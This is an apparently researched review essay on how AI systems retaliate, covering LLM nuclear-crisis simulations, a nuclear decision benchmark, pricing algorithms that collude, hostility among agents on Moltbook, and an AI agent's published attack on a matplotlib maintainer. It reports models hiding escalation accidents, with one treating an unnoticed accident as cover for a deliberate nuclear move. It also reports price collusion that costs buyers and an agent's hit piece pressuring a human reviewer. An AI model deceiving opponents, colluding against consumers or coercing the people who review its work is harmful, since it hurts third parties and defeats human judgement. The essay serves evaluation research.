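| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 80 | Major conventional operations |
| 125 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several such strikes, with a threat of worse |
| 850 | Nuclear threat against major cities |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

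Actions at level 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the list. Only the side that had the accident was told that the move was accidental.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached level 450 or higher. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Payne also counted how often the opponent de-escalated on the turn after a threat or a nuclear action:

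| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued an explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threat | 285 | 27% |
| Took any action at level 125 or above | 268 | 25% |
| Took an action at level 450 or above | 28 | 14% |

The last row covers 4 of 28 cases, or about 14 per cent, although Payne's main text gives 18 per cent for the same threshold. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred and more often provoked escalation than compliance. That would fit the spiral model, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

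Deterrence means preventing further escalation, but these figures measure whether the opponent backed down. Payne counts 208 of the 285 explicit threats as failures, including cases where the opponent stayed where it was rather than escalating. If a state threatens to respond to an invasion and the other side keeps its army at the border, the threat may have fully succeeded.

The count of 28 also leaves out some of the most successful nuclear actions, the strikes that won the game at once, because there was no next turn in which to observe the opponent. This resembles the selection effect that Fearon found in records of crises. The figures also do not include how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so they cannot show whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

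GPT-5.2 issued 241 explicit threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude issued 34 and usually followed them with forceful action. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. A record of carrying out threats therefore made little difference to the immediate response, although the models did note it in their written assessments. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer and treated its restraint as a reason to press harder.

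### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent did not know about could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Opponents usually took accidents as evidence of aggression.

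In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this kind of misreading starts a feud between two decent groups. It also shows why GPT-4's forgiveness in the earlier experiment may not carry over to a crisis. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner made mistakes, whereas Payne's models had to consider that possibility on their own while under attack.

In the simulation, each model saw a record of its opponent's last five turns, and a nuclear action that went far beyond the opponent's signal stayed in the record for longer. Payne intended this to imitate how people remember betrayals. But an accident could look exactly like a betrayal, so the record could keep a model suspicious of its opponent over something nobody had intended.

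A model's silence about an accident is not strong evidence that it was prone to conflict. Its opponent would have had little reason to believe a claim of accident, because an aggressor could make the same claim as easily. Under Payne's rules, an accident could also gain territory for the side that had it.

### What the rules rewarded

No model chose any of the eight actions below zero in any game, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which the models did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their choices. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

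A simpler explanation is the rules of the game. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' action levels. A side that got 5 points ahead won outright. If both sides carry out major conventional operations (level 80), neither gains territory. If one side instead returns to its old positions (level 0), the gap is 80, and if it makes a minimal concession (level −5), the gap is 85. The concession therefore loses more territory and brings no benefit under the rules.

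Each side could gain territory only at the other's expense, so restraint could not bring gains to both. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a peace settlement did not count as a success for either side. One rule even made nuclear use more attractive, because threats against cities had their full effect on territory only once either side had reached level 450.

The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, allies were watching for signs of weakness and would defect to the rival if they saw any. In another, the model was told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In a third, it was told that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A human player who wanted to win under these instructions might not have made concessions either.

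But the rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. In the scenario about watching allies, Claude and Gemini reached level 850 in a game of 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns, and one side finished less than half a point behind the other. Payne calls this game a stalemate, though he also writes that every contest produced a winner. So two restrained players could keep the peace even under rules that rewarded escalation.

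In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. Payne argues that they escalated because they trusted it not to respond. This is the best evidence in the simulation for the deterrence model. In scenarios with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games and reached level 450 or higher in all of them. In one of these games, the side with more territory on turn 15 would take everything, and GPT-5.2 was losing. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and launched a limited nuclear strike, which won the game.

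The deadlines came with different stories, including threats of a first strike and of the overthrow of the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Either way, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have described GPT-5.2 as excessively passive. The change under deadlines fits repeated-game theory, in which restraint is worth less when there is no later round. It also means that a peaceful record in long games is weak evidence of how a model will act when it is about to lose.

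### Nuclear questions without an opponent

If a contest for territory encourages escalation, models should escalate less in a test without one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 situations written by international relations specialists. In 76 of them, the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The models had no opponent to beat and no score. The researchers asked each question five times, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers.

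The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

The 1.9 per cent figure is a rate per decision, whereas 95 per cent is the share of games in Payne's simulation that reached level 450. Those games contained about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides, and one decision at that level was enough to put a game in the category. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. Payne's category also contains some actions that are only threats. The simulation's rules and prompts probably raised the rate of escalation,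 but by less than a comparison of 95 per cent with 2 per cent suggests.

The benchmark has the opposite weakness. A single answer can show that a model is willing to threaten, but distinguishing deterrence from proneness to conflict also requires knowing whether the threat would have worked and whether the model would have stopped once the other side backed down.

### How much depends on the wording

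The results of all these experiments may reflect the prompt more than the model. Jensen and colleagues attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists when they change things that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the options. By that test, many of the answers were unstable. When they ran each escalation question five times, reordering the options each time, the answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts, and in at least four runs for 67 per cent.

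They also describe earlier studies that found the same problem. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions in a military crisis when the researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A government that used such a model for advice might get a different recommendation depending on the language the model reasoned in.

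However, a change in behaviour is not always a sign of instability. A model that forgives a defection after learning that its partner makes mistakes, or fights harder when the last turn will decide everything, is responding to relevant facts. GPT-4's unforgiving play in the original experiment persisted under different labels and currencies, but changed when the researchers added a relevant fact. This makes it one of the more robust results, although the model is old and the test was small.

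The roles researchers assign cause another difficulty. Payne told the models that the leader of one of the two states was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Gemini, playing this leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was useful, which sounds like Brodie's advice to seem irrational. Claude wrote much the same when it played the same leader. Payne replies that every model played both states and that the differences between models persisted. This is a fair answer regarding how the models acted, but their remarks about their own personalities are still not good evidence that they have them.

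Affonso planned to test cover stories, goals and personality prompts but did not do so on a large scale, and the leading models completed only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-4o mini's results illustrate how much the design can matter. It cooperated in 50 per cent of moves in Affonso's games of cooperation and 88 per cent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's comparable tournament with long matches. The games, opponents and horizons all differed, so neither figure is the model's true level of cooperation.

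### Whether another prisoner's dilemma would help

A more basic objection is that we would learn little from another prisoner's dilemma, however carefully researchers worded it, because models have been trained on a great deal of text about the game. Neutral labels such as F and J hide the names of the moves, but the payoffs still identify the game. A model that plays something close to tit for tat may be reproducing textbook advice, and it might behave differently in a dispute over a late delivery or a deleted file, where nobody has labelled the moves.

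Payne and Alloui-Cros answer part of this objection. They varied the chance that a match would end and included unfamiliar opponents, so a model could not rely only on recalling a winning strategy. The Google model adapted its play to the length of the match, and its explanations mentioned the time horizon more often than the OpenAI model's did. This is reasonable evidence that the Google model was doing more than reciting known strategies, but it does not show that the model would retaliate in the same way outside the game.

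Conflict-proneness is supposed to appear across many situations, and Affonso's wider set of games allows a rough check of this. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma generally also showed more trust when they had to hand over money and hope for a return. But they did not demand less in bargaining, so a tester could not have used the prisoner's dilemma to predict which models would demand the most. One model that cooperated 70 per cent of the time asked for about as large a share of a disputed sum as models that hardly cooperated.

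Jensen and colleagues found something similar in decisions about nuclear policy. Their questions covered escalation, arms control, the pursuit of nuclear weapons and intervention against other states' nuclear programmes. No model was equally forceful in all four areas, and the most forceful model in one area was often not the most forceful in another. The models differed most on escalation. On whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, none of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance could explain.

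These results are evidence against treating retaliation in one game as a sign of a general taste for conflict. Some narrower dispositions may still carry over between similar disputes, as the trust results suggest. Finding them would require testing the same version of a model in disputes that differ in stakes, wording and opponent. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests as new models are released. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models shortly, and in Affonso's data the changes from one generation to the next are as large as most of the differences between developers.

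## Retaliation by AI systems in markets and online

Shops retaliate against each other by cutting prices, and many now leave pricing to software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing tools report that their algorithms are self-learning. Economists have studied how self-learning algorithms respond to a price cut in simulated markets and, less directly, in real ones.

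### Price wars between learning programs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of programs compete as sellers of similar products. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from charging each possible price in each situation, and it updated an estimate whenever it tried that price in that situation. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chose one at random, which it did less often over time.

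The programs could choose from 15 prices. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each unit cost 1 to supply. Sellers who cared only about the current period would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.92. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. After several hundred thousand periods or more, their profits had settled about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

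Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, after which both programs followed the strategies they had learned. The other program cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that had cut its price first lost money overall. The table covers pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78. The last column gives a reaction coefficient measured in prices, calculated from the published figures.

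| Price forced on one program | Size of the cut | Other program's cut in the next period | Second cut divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 2% | 13% | 6 |
| 1.58 | 11% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 1.43 | 20% | 13% | 0.7 |

The response hardly depended on the size of the offence. A reader might call the program punitive after seeing only the first row, or lenient after seeing only the last. In Richardson's equations, a coefficient of 6 on both sides would mean endless escalation, but these price wars ended quickly because the programs returned to high prices however the war had begun.

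None of the programs learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that both programs kept trying random prices during training, so a pair using grim trigger would soon have been stuck in a price war. Noise caused the same problem in Axelrod's tournaments.

Two further tests support the view that the threat of a price war kept prices high. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future losses counted for much less, the extra profit fell from over 80 per cent of the possible gain to 16 per cent. Programs that could not punish anyone, because they had no memory of past prices, earned little more than competitive profits.

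### Whether the programs were punishing anything

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same price wars. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average, the program that made the cut later lost about six times what it had gained.

They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. This does not harm the competitor, which gains customers. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the competitor responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut, and both prices later recovered. In about nine out of ten pairs, the programs would have returned to the same high prices from any possible combination of prices. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as a sign of robust cooperation.

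Punishing price rises is compatible with deterrence, because a seller that leaves its price alone still avoids punishment. Stronger evidence against the deterrence reading comes from calculating the best possible plan against each program, including plans with repeated price cuts. These plans would have raised a program's profits by 17.5 per cent on average, but the programs never found them because they had stopped experimenting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because neither program tried the price cuts that would have been profitable.

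They also paired programs that had trained separately. Prices fell from about 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, so the programs had learned to keep prices high with one particular partner. Against a program playing grim trigger, 77 per cent of the programs cut their price within four periods and set off permanent punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested programs that had stopped learning, but a program in use might adapt to a seller that exploited it. When they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also describes theoretical conditions under which Q-learning sellers do learn to punish deviations and reward cooperation. There is strong evidence that these programs start price wars and that a single price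 cut usually loses money, but much weaker evidence that this threat keeps prices high. A program can appear to retaliate with good judgement even if it has no rule for distinguishing a rival's harmful actions from helpful ones.

### Petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no record showed which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations might have adopted the software because their business was already changing, so the economists used adoption decisions at headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

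In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues report that the software raised margins only at stations with local competition. In markets with two stations, they found that margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted it but did not change if only one did.

Better demand estimates alone don't easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped stations without competitors. The pattern fits the deterrence reading, in which a station avoids cutting its price because its competitor's software would quickly respond. But the study measures margins, not punishments, and two programs that had never learned the value of undercutting each other could produce the same margins. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, write that adoption "may have softened competition".

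### Language models that fear price wars

Language models can set prices without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, in runs of 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans it could read in the next period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or collusion.

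Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues tried. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability than when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. The researchers report that a newer model, GPT-5.2, also reached high prices.

To find out whether fear of retaliation contributed, they went back to early points in the runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which might have affected its choice. But when they inserted sentences about undercutting and erased the notes in the same way, prices fell by a similar amount, so the content of the sentences mattered. This is good experimental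 evidence that an expectation of retaliation can restrain a pricing model, although few of the original plans mentioned price wars.

The models' actual retaliation was mild. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a model cut its price by about 1 cent in the period after a competitor cut its price by 10 cents. Later cuts would bring the total to about 2 cents if the competitor immediately returned to its old price. Under the other instructions, the first cut was only 0.2 cents. These estimates come from price changes that the models chose themselves, so they are a poor guide to how a model would respond to a sudden, large cut. They do suggest that, given such mild retaliation, a model may overestimate the risk of a price war.

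### When deterrence harms the buyers

In these markets, retaliation could deter price-cutting, which buyers want. In the simulated markets of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, buyers paid about 1.78, roughly a fifth more than the 1.47 they would have paid under competition. Buyers benefit when sellers retaliate, because a price war lowers prices, but they lose when the threat of retaliation keeps sellers from cutting prices.

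In Axelrod's tournaments, retaliating against exploiters also protected bystanders. Between sellers, retaliation harms bystanders. A seller who keeps undercutting its competitors is defecting in the game between sellers, but buyers benefit from the lower prices and lose out if retaliation ends them. Prompt, brief and forgiving retaliation is good at sustaining cooperation between the parties, but whether that cooperation is worth sustaining depends on who else it affects.

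### Hostility among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post and comment and people can only watch. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of about 148,000 agents in the site's first month, from 27 January to 28 February 2026. They used a language model to label every comment that was openly antagonistic towards another agent. Most of these comments got no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents tend to disengage from hostility rather than escalate it.

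That conclusion needs a comparison with how often the agents replied to friendly comments, because the agents seldom replied to anything. Nearly two-thirds of posts got no comments, and only 0.5 per cent of conversations included a reply to a reply. An agent that ignored an insult may have shown restraint or may never have returned to read it.

Hostility did spread within threads. Of the comments below hostile posts, 13.7 per cent were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent below other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9 per cent of later comments were too, compared with 11.1 per cent otherwise. Some of this may have been retaliation, but the figures don't show whether the agents who had been attacked wrote the hostile comments. A contentious topic could also have provoked both the first hostile remark and the later ones.

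Agents on Moltbook had little to gain from retaliating. A threat works best on someone the agent will meet again, and only 2.9 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, meaning two agents had commented on each other's posts. The clearest attempt at enforcement was complaining about spam. Agents published roughly 600,000 automated posts for trading a token, more than half of all posts in the study, and Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints in other communities. The complaints did not penalise the spammers, and the study does not measure whether they led any spammer to post less.

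Feng and colleagues cite research by Li, who found that humans had started many of Moltbook's viral episodes. Their study is therefore good evidence of what appeared on the site but weaker evidence of how agents respond to an attack when nobody is directing them.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent's account, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the request because, as PC Gamer reports, the task was open only to human contributors. According to Willison (2026), the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

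In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that the agent acted autonomously and was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. The rejection of the code and the agent's blog post are well documented, but it is much less certain how far a person was responsible for the post. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog entry about the case, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

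The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, according to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, and did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. Jonas' Corner, a blog that retells the story, adds that the operator had written aggressive traits into the agent's personality file but had not directly ordered it to do harm. If that is right, the attack may reflect the personality the operator chose more than any model's own tendencies. The operator's account is also weak evidence, because it is anonymous and comes from the person responsible.

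Shambaugh broke no promise to the agent by closing the request. He was applying his project's rules, so the attack resembles the counter-punishment that discouraged the students in Nikiforakis's experiment from enforcing cooperation. Because it was public and named Shambaugh, this one attack could have deterred other maintainers from rejecting code written by agents.

The attack made little sense as a way to build a reputation, though. An agent's operator, unlike Schelling's insurance company, can drop the agent's account and open another, and a maintainer who gave in to this agent would have had no assurance about the next agent. The agent later apologised, according to Matt in *Misaligned PRs*, and the apology weakened any threat it had made.

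## Which patterns of retaliation should count as a warning sign

A single attack like the one on Shambaugh is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in other disputes. An act is evidence of conflict-proneness only if conflict-prone agents do it more often than other agents. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that difference should raise the estimated probability that an agent is conflict-prone.

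In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 100 are conflict-prone. When another party cheats them, 95 per cent of the conflict-prone agents retaliate, as do 90 per cent of the others. So 95 conflict-prone agents and 810 others retaliate, and learning that an agent retaliated raises the probability that it is conflict-prone from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent (95/905).

Suppose the cheat then goes back to cooperating and repairs the damage. If 70 per cent of 100 conflict-prone agents keep punishing anyway, compared with 10 per cent of 900 others, then 70 of the 160 agents that keep punishing are conflict-prone, or 44 per cent. An agent that stops has only a 3.6 per cent chance of being conflict-prone. A tester would have to see about 36 independent provoked reprisals to get evidence as strong as one refusal to stop after amends.

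Innocent explanations make a pattern more common among ordinary agents, and so weaker evidence of conflict-proneness. If amends were often insincere, and 40 per cent of ordinary agents therefore kept punishing after amends were made, the probability that an agent who did so was conflict-prone would fall from 44 per cent to 16. A useful test has to rule out the innocent explanation as well as elicit the pattern.

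### Starting a quarrel or enlarging it

An agent that strikes first is not retaliating. By Myerson's measure, it also weakens its own deterrent, because its partners can no longer protect themselves by behaving well. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) measures a similar tendency in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a "troublemaking" score, which is the share of occasions on which a player defects without provocation.

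An agent may also strike first because it is frightened, as Jervis's vulnerable countries do, or because it misunderstands the rules. Fontana and colleagues checked for misunderstanding by quizzing their three language models on the payoffs, the score and past moves, and the models were 80 to 100 per cent accurate on most questions. A tester can check for fear by running the same dispute with and without the risk that a surprise attack would cripple the agent. Striking first is most worrying when the agent could safely wait and would do better by cooperating.

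It is a warning sign if a model returns more harm than it received (a reaction coefficient above 1), because a quarrel grows when both sides do this. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, wrote scenarios in which someone has broken an agreement or done unjustified harm. The model chooses a punishment that is too harsh for the harm done, proportionate or too lenient. They reason that a lenient punishment may not deter, while a harsh one does more damage than deterrence needs.

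That reasoning works best when every offence is detected. An employer who catches only one theft in ten needs a larger fine to deter theft, and that fine would be scored as harsh on this test. A tester should therefore also vary the chance of detection and see whether the punishment changes with it.

A large response may be partly self-protection. In an experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a number, with payoffs like those of two firms deciding how much to produce. The experimenters made the opponent raise its number to 5.625, and the agent responded with 5. Its most profitable response would have been about 4.7, so only the last 0.3 was punishment that reduced its own profit. If both agents had the same profit formula, that 0.3 lowered the agent's profit by about 0.1 points and its opponent's by about 1.8. When the opponent dropped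 to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75, the number that earns the pair the most if both choose it.

### Refusing to end a quarrel

Continuing to punish a partner who is cooperating again removes the partner's reason to cooperate. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes scenarios that can test for this. In one, the model reads that its partner cooperated for three rounds and then defected. In another, the partner defected earlier but has cooperated in the last two rounds to rebuild trust. A model that retaliates to restore cooperation should be much more willing to cooperate in the second case. If it responds the same way to both, it is ignoring the partner's attempt to rebuild trust.

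A third scenario, in which the partner has only apologised, is a weaker test because the partner can apologise without giving anything up. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines whether language models that apologise after a defection go on to cooperate, and whether some pay compensation while continuing to defect. An agent that had met partners who kept defecting after they apologised would have good reason to wait for a change in behaviour.

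Inertia can also look like a grudge, since a model that has retaliated once may keep defecting because it tends to repeat its own moves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares how strongly five models' choices depended on their own previous move and on their partner's. Their own move mattered more in all five, by a modest margin for Claude and a substantially larger one for the others. A tester can check for inertia by inserting an unprovoked defection by the model into the record. If the model then defects for as long as it does after retaliating, inertia explains its behaviour better than a grudge.

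An agent that ignores evidence of error will prolong a quarrel that began by accident. Evaluators can test for this by repeating the same harm with and without good evidence that it was an accident, such as a log that neither side could have altered. GPT-4 passed a simple version of this test when Akata and colleagues told it that its partner sometimes made mistakes.

Refusing to accept a bare excuse is different, because an agent that accepts every excuse invites false ones. If a partner makes accidental mistakes in 5% of rounds, one claimed accident in a 20-round game is unremarkable, but six or more genuine accidents would happen in only about one game in 3,000. An agent that accepts the first claim and punishes after the sixth is weighing the evidence. Testers should therefore vary both whether there is evidence and how reliable it is.

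### Punishing the wrong party

Retaliating against a legitimate sanction is a warning sign because it discourages people from enforcing rules, as it did in Nikiforakis's experiment. A tester can have the agent agree to a rule and a penalty, then apply the penalty in one run where the agent broke the rule and in another where it didn't. If the agent retaliates equally in both runs, that suggests it treats any penalty as an attack.

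Before drawing that conclusion, the tester must check that the agent knew the rule and could see that it had broken the rule. A penalty larger than the agreed one would also give the agent a legitimate grievance. Appealing to a referee should not count as retaliation. Outside a test, the parties may disagree about which sanctions are legitimate, as governments do in a trade war.

Retaliation that harms third parties is worrying because they did nothing to deserve it and may retaliate themselves. An experimenter can test for it by letting an agent choose between two punishments that are equally severe for the offender and reduce the agent's own payoff equally, but one of which also hurts a bystander. Choosing the one that hurts the bystander suggests spite or indifference to bystanders. The same harm is much weaker evidence when the agent has no way to punish only the offender. For example,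 withdrawing from a joint project hurts every member, whoever caused the trouble.

The agent may also have mistaken a bystander for the offender, as people can when punishment is anonymous. In a public goods game, the timing of punishment helps identify its cause. An agent that punishes high contributors in the opening round has nothing to avenge, because no one has punished it yet. If an agent punishes high contributors in later rounds, the tester can check whether it punishes more after being punished itself. If it does not punish more, revenge is a poor explanation, though confusion and general spite remain possible.

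### Punishment that can teach nobody

When an agent pays to hurt an offender and nobody will find out, the punishment can't deter anyone. Testers can adapt Crockett and colleagues' hidden-punishment design to AI models by adding a price for each unit of harm. The amount an agent will pay indicates how strongly it wants to punish, provided that the test also includes cases in which the other party was not to blame.

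The innocent explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the agent has a policy of carrying out every threat. It may have adopted the policy because exceptions would make its threats less believable, and may follow it even when nobody would notice an exception. In a test where punishment is hidden, such an agent would behave like a vengeful one. A tester could tell the two apart by letting the agent announce in advance that it will not punish in secret, because an agent that cares only about deterrence has no reason to refuse.

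Models may also doubt that the punishment is secret. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) include signs of monitoring among the features of a situation that could change an AI system's behavior. The tester should ask the model who will learn of the punishment and discard runs in which it answers incorrectly. A model that answers correctly may still suspect that it is being tested.

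### The agent that never responds

An agent that never retaliates would avoid most of these warning signs but would be easy to exploit. A suitable test for this pairs the agent with a partner that begins with small defections and increases them if the agent does not respond. Leniency towards the first few defections may be sensible if mistakes are common. The agent may also protect itself without retaliating, for example by reporting the partner to someone with authority over both of them.

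Most scores assume that more of a good quality is better, which is wrong for readiness to retaliate. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a formula in which an agent can have too little or too much of a propensity:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

P is the probability of handling a task well, θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how sharply performance changes near the limits, and A scales the peak to 1.

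Suppose the scale for readiness to retaliate runs from −3 to 3 and the ideal band for some task runs from −1 to 1. The researchers' adjustment for a band of this width and a basic slope of 1 gives a = 2.72. An agent's chance of doing well is then 100 per cent at 0, 57 per cent at either limit of the band, and 7 per cent one point beyond either limit. A submissive agent at −3 and a feuding agent at 3 each do well about once in 200 attempts.

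Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on four propensities, including risk aversion but not retaliation, and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. To apply the method to retaliation, researchers would have to agree on the band for each kind of dispute, and the band should change with the chance of error and the number of remaining rounds.

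### What the existing rates leave out

Common measures of retaliation miss the most informative part of a dispute. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) compares language models with the classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It defines retaliation as defecting in the round immediately after the opponent defects, and forgiveness as cooperating in that round. By these definitions, tit for tat, grim trigger and a player who always defects all have a retaliation rate of 100 per cent and a forgiveness rate of zero.

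Singh and colleagues' table gives the same two scores to tit for tat and constant defection, and omits grim trigger. Some of its other figures do not fit the definitions. Since a player must either cooperate or defect after an opponent's defection, the two rates should total about 100 per cent, but the table lists 43.3 and 37.6 for a random player. It also lists a forgiveness rate of zero for a player who always cooperates. The definitions are therefore a safer basis for judging the method than the reported scores.

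A longer record distinguishes the strategies. In the next table, the partner cooperates in rounds 1 to 3, defects in round 4 and cooperates in rounds 5 to 10. The last column describes a second game, in which the partner defects in every round from round 4 onward.

| Strategy | Defections in rounds 1–4 | Move in round 5 | Defections in rounds 6–10 | Defections in rounds 5–10 if the partner keeps defecting |
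|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0 | Defects | 0 | 6 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | Defects | 5 | 6 |
| Always defect | 4 | Defects | 5 | 6 |
| Pavlov | 0 | Defects | 5 | 3 |
| Tit for two tats | 0 | Cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |

The retaliation and forgiveness rates use only the move in round 5 of the first game, where the first four strategies all make the same move. The number of defections in rounds 6 to 10 separates tit for tat from grim trigger. The opening rounds identify the constant defector, and the second game distinguishes a lenient player from one who never responds.

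Even this test needs a follow-up, because a model that defects in all five of the later rounds may be exploiting a patient partner rather than retaliating permanently, as grim trigger does. Pavlov, for example, keeps defecting because each defection against a partner that keeps cooperating earns it 5 points. If the partner defected once more, Pavlov would get 1 point and go back to cooperating, whereas grim trigger would keep defecting. A single reprisal from the partner would therefore help to distinguish exploitation from permanent retaliation.

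Payne and Alloui-Cros measure how often a model cooperates after a round in which only it defected. This rate distinguishes tit for tat, which returns to cooperation after such a round, from grim trigger, which keeps defecting. But the rate also counts cases where the model's defection was unprovoked, so a low rate can reflect persistent exploitation as well as a grudge. A tester can distinguish the two by scripting the partner's moves.

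Fontana and colleagues also count what they call "penalties", cases in which an opponent defects and then returns to cooperation but the player keeps defecting. This is the right behavior to count, but their opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. An opponent therefore returned to cooperation by chance and not to make amends, and constant defection was the most profitable strategy. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated, which may have been a profitable choice in these games. The measure would be more informative if the opponents responded to the model's moves.

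### From one game to a disposition

Even a well-designed count describes behaviour in one kind of game. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a propensity is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which means that the glass would break if something struck it. They write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given the situation π and the system's properties θ. To measure a propensity, researchers keep the system fixed, change the incentives in the situation and record how the probability changes.

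An overall rate of punishment can hide whether an agent punishes more often when punishment could deter. Suppose somebody could learn from the punishment in half of all tests. Agent A punishes in 90 per cent of those tests and 10 per cent of the rest, while agent B punishes in 50 per cent of both. Both agents have an overall rate of 50 per cent, even though only A's punishments are concentrated where they could deter.

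Their first step is to specify the system being tested. A language model may behave differently once it has an operator's instructions, a memory and internet access. Testing the models behind MJ Rathbun without its personality file would have measured a different system from the one that attacked Shambaugh.

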